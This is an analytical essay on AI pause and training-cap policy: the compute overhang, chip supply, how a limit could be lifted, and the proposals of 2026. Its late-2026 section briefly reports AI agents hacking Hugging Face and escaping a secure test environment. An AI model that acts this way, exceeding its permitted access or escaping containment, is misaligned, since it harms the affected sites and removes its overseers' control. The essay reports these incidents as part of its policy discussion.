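Jeffrey Heninger doubted that chips would keep improving if AI developers stopped buying them. A training cap would reduce demand less than that, because the largest runs use only a small part of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers had compute equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both still hold, and other developers are similar, final runs take up less than a quarter of the leading developers' compute and less than a tenth of the world's.

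Customers would also use much of the computing capacity that large training runs left free. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI-generated text and code seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) made a similar point about an industry on course to spend nearly $700 billion this year. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May.

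But companies also buy chips because they expect better models, so a cap that made future models less impressive could make them cut back. A few buyers would make that decision. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The companies leading the build-out already spend most of their operating profits on chips and data centres.

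A training cap would end with a stockpile of computing capacity even after a large cut in chip spending, unless chip sales collapsed. Suppose spending on AI chips stopped growing while the chips kept improving by 49% a year. The industry now adds about as much capacity in a year as the world already has, so two years of flat spending would add nearly three times the present stock, bringing the total to about four times today's. The jump would then be worth six months of progress instead of eight or nine.

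Companies have also committed to many of the data centres that would hold the chips. The largest site today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Meta plans to have a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI.

### Engineers and AI researchers

Engineers would have little reason to leave under a training cap, since most of their work would continue. The main exception is the small group who know how to keep a very large run going for months. They could practise only at the capped size, so the first run after the pause would probably go worse.

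A full halt would do much more damage. Lockheed's records suggest a forgetting rate of about 15% a year. At that rate, people who came back after two years would be about 28% less productive. Some would not come back, because, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes, exciting progress is part of what attracts researchers to leading companies.

AI models could replace some of the lost knowledge. A stored model stays unchanged during a pause, and researchers could use it on the first day afterward. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI, and Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents they use has recently been doubling about every month.

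AI researchers would not necessarily close the gap. They would speed up work after a pause, but they would also have sped up the two years of work that the pause prevented, so they could help a company catch up only if research went faster afterwards than it would have without the pause. This might happen under a training cap, because developers could use the compute from final runs for experiments instead. Experiments already take most of the research compute, so the switch could at most double the compute for experiments, which by Cotra's square-root rule would raise research output by no more than about 40%. Any gain would appear during the cap, in better models below the limit, and would not add to the jump at the end.

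An Epoch AI report by Phil Trammell, listed in *AI software progress*, argues that even millions of AI researchers may also be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. Ho adds that if methods bring large gains only in large runs, research alone cannot replace compute.

### When investors stop AI instead

A collapse in investment, which may have begun, would resemble a chip halt more than a training cap. A stock market crash in November 2026 wiped out about $3 trillion, and some commentators blamed the Democrats' election victory and fear of regulation. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reply that AI stocks had been falling for weeks before the election because investors doubted that revenue would justify the spending. In October, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend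 $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

A law can ban large training runs while the chips for them sit in data centres. After a crash, anyone who can still pay may use the chips, so no backlog of banned runs builds up. Bankrupt companies might sell their chips cheaply, as telecoms companies sold optical fibre after the dot-com boom, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades.

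The main overhang after a crash would come from better chips that few people had bought. After two years, a dollar would buy about 2.2 times as much performance. If spending immediately returned to its old level, a developer could gain about three and a half months of progress this way. But investors would probably return one at a time, as they did after the AI winters. When a law expires, by contrast, every company can start on the same day, and companies that know the date can order equipment and plan their training runs in advance.

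A legal pause could also cause a crash if investors had been investing in expectation of the better models it prevented, or it could leave developers richer. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that AI companies must pay for one research cycle after another while also building enough capacity for their customers, so a coordinated slowdown could ease the strain on their finances. They could later spend any savings on larger training runs. Hsiao says there is no public evidence that cost pressure motivated the recent calls to slow down.

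### Is AI a special case?

The main argument that AI is special is that developers can easily use more chips. They can train much the same kind of model on ten times as many and expect a predictable improvement in technical scores, whereas Craig Breedlove had to build a new kind of car around a jet engine and lost most of the benefit to air resistance. Chips would also still have buyers during a training cap.

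Software is also quick to copy. Electric cars spread slowly because companies had to build factories and charging points, but an AI company can replace the model that serves all its customers within days, on computers that are already running. Use could therefore jump almost as soon as performance did.

Ideas also spread between companies, which could widen the jump. With methods improving threefold a year, a developer would need only a ninth of today's compute to match today's best models after a two-year cap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, puts the rate far higher. If so, many more companies would have reached the cap by the time it ended, and the leaders would no longer be ahead.

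A commenter on Heninger's study argues in *What are we trying to model here or find examples of?* that many improvements would arrive together, including faster chips, more realistic tests of AI models, and robots ready for AI to control. The commenter also expects that a war would probably have ended the pause, so governments would be spending as much as they could.

The best argument that AI is not special is that AI companies learn by building. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Each new model also brings in revenue, investment, recruits and user data, which help the company build the next one. Two years of capped training runs would weaken some of these effects, so when the cap ended, a company could not immediately reach the level it would have reached without it.

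After AlexNet, AI developers took about six years to scale up their use of graphics chips, partly because they had to learn how to split one training run across many of them. They now know how to do that at very large scale, so scaling up again would be faster, but a sevenfold increase in one step would still cause new failures. A commenter in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* expects progress after a pause to catch up gradually and only in part.

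Sales of AI services also help pay for the next generation of AI chips, whereas the development of jet engines did not depend on record cars. A long pause in AI is therefore more likely to damage the supply of chips, which makes a large jump afterward less likely.

AI could probably absorb a stockpile of chips much faster than earlier technologies absorbed their inputs. It is less certain that a pause would leave a very large stockpile. A cap on training would probably leave one if chips were in short supply, but a longer or broader pause might not.

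### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the disagreement is about how much compute can achieve without better methods. AI Impacts asks how much weaker a GPT-4-sized training run would have been in 2018, four years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. If methods improve threefold a year, the 2018 run would have been about as good as a 2022 run with an eightieth of GPT-4's compute. If they improve 1.6-fold a year, it would have been as good as a 2022 run with about a seventh. People who believe the lower rate should expect a larger jump from stockpiled chips.

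The size of the jump also depends on whether companies would keep buying chips at the present pace if they could not use them for larger training runs. Customer demand suggests they would for a year or two, but this is untested, and the November crash has made it less certain.

The disagreement also concerns how a pause would end. The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 ended over a few days, while American officials loosened the recombinant DNA rules over several years. If officials raised a training cap gradually, developers would use new chips in larger runs as the chips arrived, and few would be waiting at the end. If the cap ended all at once, its length would matter a great deal. Pauses often overrun, as the test halt did. If a training cap planned for two years lasted three, and chip production kept growing 2.6-fold a year, there would be about 18 times as many chips as at the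 start, enough for slightly more than a year's worth of progress in one step.

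## How to design limits on AI when stalls may end abruptly

The people who design a cap on training runs can shrink the jump that follows it by choosing what the cap covers, how long it lasts and how it ends. But many people who have thought about these choices doubt that governments should pause AI at all.

### Positions on pausing

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire by creating an overhang. She expected that safety researchers, who learn a great deal from testing the newest models, would fall behind during the pause, and that some development would move to countries without one.

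The estimates for a two-year training cap support only part of Belrose's argument. When the cap ended, AI would jump ahead by eight or nine months of progress, but it would still be about half a year behind where it would have been without the cap. A cap therefore delays progress much less than its length suggests, but it does not make dangerous models arrive earlier. Belrose's argument is stronger about the jump itself, when safety researchers would have the least warning.

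Jeffrey Heninger thinks governments could hold AI back for decades without disaster. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he points to American nuclear power. Regulators made new reactors uneconomical, and after 1978 the next plant to be both started and finished did not open until 2023. Someone told this in 1978 might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse, but other industries kept growing. Heninger was replying to people such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who gave a century without AI a more than 50% chance of ending in death or severe decline, and gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world.

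Heninger argues that a research centre crushed by regulation usually doesn't reappear in another country, and that governments can prevent an invention more easily than stop its spread. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently. He adds that AI depends on a few suppliers and on large amounts of compute, which governments can track.

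Fish farming is a counterexample, since Americans bought farmed fish from countries that allowed it. AI may also be harder to contain than most of Heninger's cases, because researchers can work remotely and anyone can copy a finished model. Heninger partly accepts this, but answers that governments can prosecute people wherever they live and can regulate chips. He also admits that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them.

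Other people think restraint cannot survive strong incentives. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds this view in a 1993 paper by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini point out that the belief helps create the pressure it describes, because anyone who expects such a machine soon has a reason to build it first. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary rules, since either would need each new generation to believe in it.

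The 1958 halt to nuclear testing ended once Khrushchev saw an advantage in resuming tests, while the American halt of 1992 has survived partly because the laboratories lost less by stopping. So a limit on AI would probably last longer if companies could still sell their existing models and improve smaller ones.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers steady development under rules. In June 2026 he proposed that advanced models go through testing and audits, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and that governments block or reverse the release of any that fail (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. But he thinks AI companies now need to slow down.

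Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks slowing down a little would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". A country that is behind may disagree. Japan, for example, left the naval treaties because it resented its smaller quota. Scientific American noted that Anthropic is a front-runner in the race it wants to slow, so it has an interest too.

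### What to freeze

Most pause proposals target training runs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes an indefinite limit on the total computation used to train a model and another on how fast it can run, with security features in the chips to verify both. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, wants companies to keep developing AI below those limits.

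In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Governments would track AI chips and check how owners used them. The draft would also ban research towards superintelligence, AI much better than people at nearly all mental work.

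The research ban is meant to stop better training methods from weakening a fixed cap. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run after four years gives the same result as one about 80 times larger that uses the original methods. A developer using 2026 methods could therefore probably beat the original GPT-4 without exceeding 10^24 operations. Without a ban on research, governments would have to lower the cap by about two-thirds every year to hold AI's abilities constant.

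Caps on training also have loopholes. Aguirre notes that a developer can use far less computation by starting from an existing model, either training it further or using it to teach a new one. A cap therefore needs to include the computation used to make the earlier model. It also has to define an operation, because the number a chip can do varies by up to a factor of ten with arithmetic precision. A limit on running speed covers only part of the hardware overhang that Anders Sandberg described, because a developer could still run many slow copies at once.

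Stopping chip production would prevent a stockpile from building up, but it would delay AI for longer and leave existing customers short of computing power. Tracking chips would let governments enforce a cap on training without cutting off the chip supply.

A narrower approach is to limit how companies use new models in their own research. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, its researchers' tools would lag by what used to be four to six months of progress. That lag would stay about the same from one model to the next, whereas a stockpile of chips keeps growing.

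The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a stricter version, which Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the best model would promise not to use it for research on frontier AI, but everyone else could use it for that. Howard claims that the frontier would, by definition, stop moving. But a rival could use the model to build a better one, and the ban would then apply to the rival. The frontier would probably move more slowly rather than stop. Howard opposes slowing AI and offered the idea as a challenge to people who say they want to slow it.

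### How to lift a limit

A training cap can end all at once, in steps, or when someone decides that AI is safe enough. The growth rates behind the earlier estimates can also be used to compare the effects of different schedules. The table assumes that developers always do the largest training run the law allows.

| Schedule | Pace of progress while the limit rises | Largest single step | Time until the limit no longer matters |
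|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen for two years, then removed | not applicable | 8 to 9 months of progress | none |
| Frozen for two years, then doubled every three months | 1.4 times the ordinary pace | 3 months | about 13 months |
| Frozen for two years, then doubled every six months | 0.9 times | 3 months | about four and a half years |
| Rises with the chip supply from the start | 0.8 times | almost none | does not apply |

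A limit that rises with the chip supply never builds up a stockpile. After two years, AI would be about a year and a half further on than at the start, the same level it would reach if a frozen cap ended all at once. Under the frozen cap, AI would be about four months behind where the rising limit would have put it after one year, and eight or nine months behind just before the cap ended. That would give people more time with weaker models, but they would then have to deal with the whole difference in one step.

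Governments could base a rising limit on chip sales, which they would need to track anyway. If sales fell, the limit would rise more slowly. But this schedule slows progress by only about a quarter, too little for anyone who thinks the next few generations of AI could be catastrophic.

Doubling the cap every three months would let progress run faster than usual for about a year. Doubling it every six months would keep progress slightly below its usual pace, but the limit would have to stay in force for more than four years, through at least one American presidential election.

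Some proposals would keep a ban in place until AI meets a test. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders said in December 2026 that companies should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

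A limit that ends only when a condition is met can stay in place indefinitely, as California's ban on new reactors has so far because nobody has met its condition. The recombinant DNA rules worked better because scientists could keep doing some experiments, which produced evidence that looser rules were safe. A condition on AI would need someone with the authority to decide whether developers had met it, and enough permitted research to produce the evidence for that decision.

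### How long a limit lasts

The default length matters because lawmakers may fail to agree on a replacement. Each extra year of a frozen cap adds about four months of progress to the step at the end. A six-month pause, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, would leave a step of only about two months, which hardly anyone would notice among ordinary releases. But every fixed-term ban in the historical cases outlasted its planned term.

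An automatic end date doesn't guarantee a short pause, while a law without one can last for decades because nobody calls a vote. A law could instead let its limits rise gradually on a set schedule if lawmakers do nothing. Regulators who wanted to keep the freeze would then have to argue for it again, and companies could not count on all restrictions ending on a single day.

The start of a limit needs planning too. The nuclear powers rushed to test before their 1958 halt, and AI companies that expected a cap on training runs would have the same reason to start their largest ones early. Governments could discourage this by setting the cap at the size of the largest run before negotiations began.

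### Keeping safety research going

Amodei thinks slowing development for even a couple of years would give researchers time to reduce the risks, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). He does not think a pause would have helped as much in 2023. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 2023 pause letter premature because the models of the time could not deceive people or pursue goals coherently. He compared studying their safety to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

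If he is right, the value of a pause depends on how closely the models available during it resemble the dangerous ones that come later. A training cap would let researchers study one generation for two years instead of a few months. But they would be studying the wrong models if the first one trained after the cap ended behaved very differently, which is another reason to raise the cap in steps.

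A full halt on research would also stop much of the safety work, because the two overlap. For example, a better way to make models follow instructions also makes them more useful. A training cap would leave companies with spare compute, but they would probably use it to improve their own models unless the rules reserved some for safety research.

Outside evaluators could continue their work under any of these limits. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees and the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI said it would do the same. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its pace, so the access is limited in practice.

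### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

AI companies began to publicly support slowing down after a summer of accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. That month, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow AI research done by AI, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

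On 12 September, Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators at every leading AI company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. He expected those governments to accept a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, more easily than testing before release, and a speed limit on AI that can improve itself to be the hardest to agree on. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

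Competitors who agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies could start safety work without waiting for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure the talks. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

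On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public exchange of 12 September, and the court will have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

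The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. So the lawsuit threatens a private pact much more than it threatens a law. Fortune reported that in late September OpenAI, acting alone, paused training for the second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

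No draft treaty to pause AI has come from a government. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Amodei's November essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. On a single day at the start of December, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits on AI, and Amodei suggested that the government be able to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning it would let the companies shape the rules in their own favour.

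By 7 December, Amodei was willing to support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He still doubted that such a pause could last and preferred measures such as national rules, chip export controls and limits on using one model's output to train another, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

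### If AI stalls by itself

AI progress could also stall without a deliberate pause, with a roughly one in ten chance of this happening before the end of 2029. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast" as he imagines, but argues for planning anyway. During a stall, governments might dismantle what they had built to manage rapid progress, then be unprepared when progress resumed.

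Nobody would know at first whether a stall would last two years or twenty, so the rules should work in both cases. One rule could require developers to notify the government before training any model with more compute than the largest run so far. This would add little burden during a stall, because almost nobody would have to file a notice while training runs were not growing. The rule would not cover a breakthrough that needed no larger run, so governments would also need people to regularly test new models from many developers.

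A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would become outdated. If chips kept improving at today's pace, a training run that cost $500 million at the start of 2026 would cost about $225 million after two years and about $170,000 after twenty. Rules meant for a handful of giant companies would then apply to thousands of small ones. Even if chips improved by only 20% a year, the same run would cost about $13 million after twenty years.

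Those prices also show how the danger could change during a long stall. If a missing idea turned up after twenty years, a small company might be able to use it, and governments that watched only the largest companies would not notice. Records of who owned large numbers of chips would help, especially after a crash in which bankrupt companies sold theirs.

Most of the people who understood advanced models would still be working in the field after a two-year stall, but many would have retired after a twenty-year one. Written records might not replace what they knew, as NASA found with the Saturn V's engines. Safety testers could preserve some of this knowledge by recording how they ran their tests, including the failures, and by repeating old tests on new models every year.

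The cost of staying prepared depends on the kind of preparation. To use invented staffing figures, an office of 200 specialists at $300,000 each would cost a government $60 million a year. If a stall has about a 5% chance of ending in any year, as an average length of 21 years suggests, the office would need to prevent about $1.2 billion of harm when AI resumed to justify its cost. In an industry as large as AI, a single serious accident could plausibly cost that much.

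Bans and slow permits do far more harm during a stall because they also stop useful work. The American ban on supersonic flight over land, for example, still applies to aircraft whose boom never reaches the ground. Governments that expected AI progress to resume could keep testing and reporting rules and let strict limits on training lapse, provided they had the legal power to restore those limits quickly.

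If AI progress never resumed, some of this money would be wasted, and officials who had warned of rapid progress would find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. But people would probably use existing models more and more during a stall, and criminals would keep finding new ways to misuse them. An office that also tested those models would have useful work even if no more capable ones were ever built.
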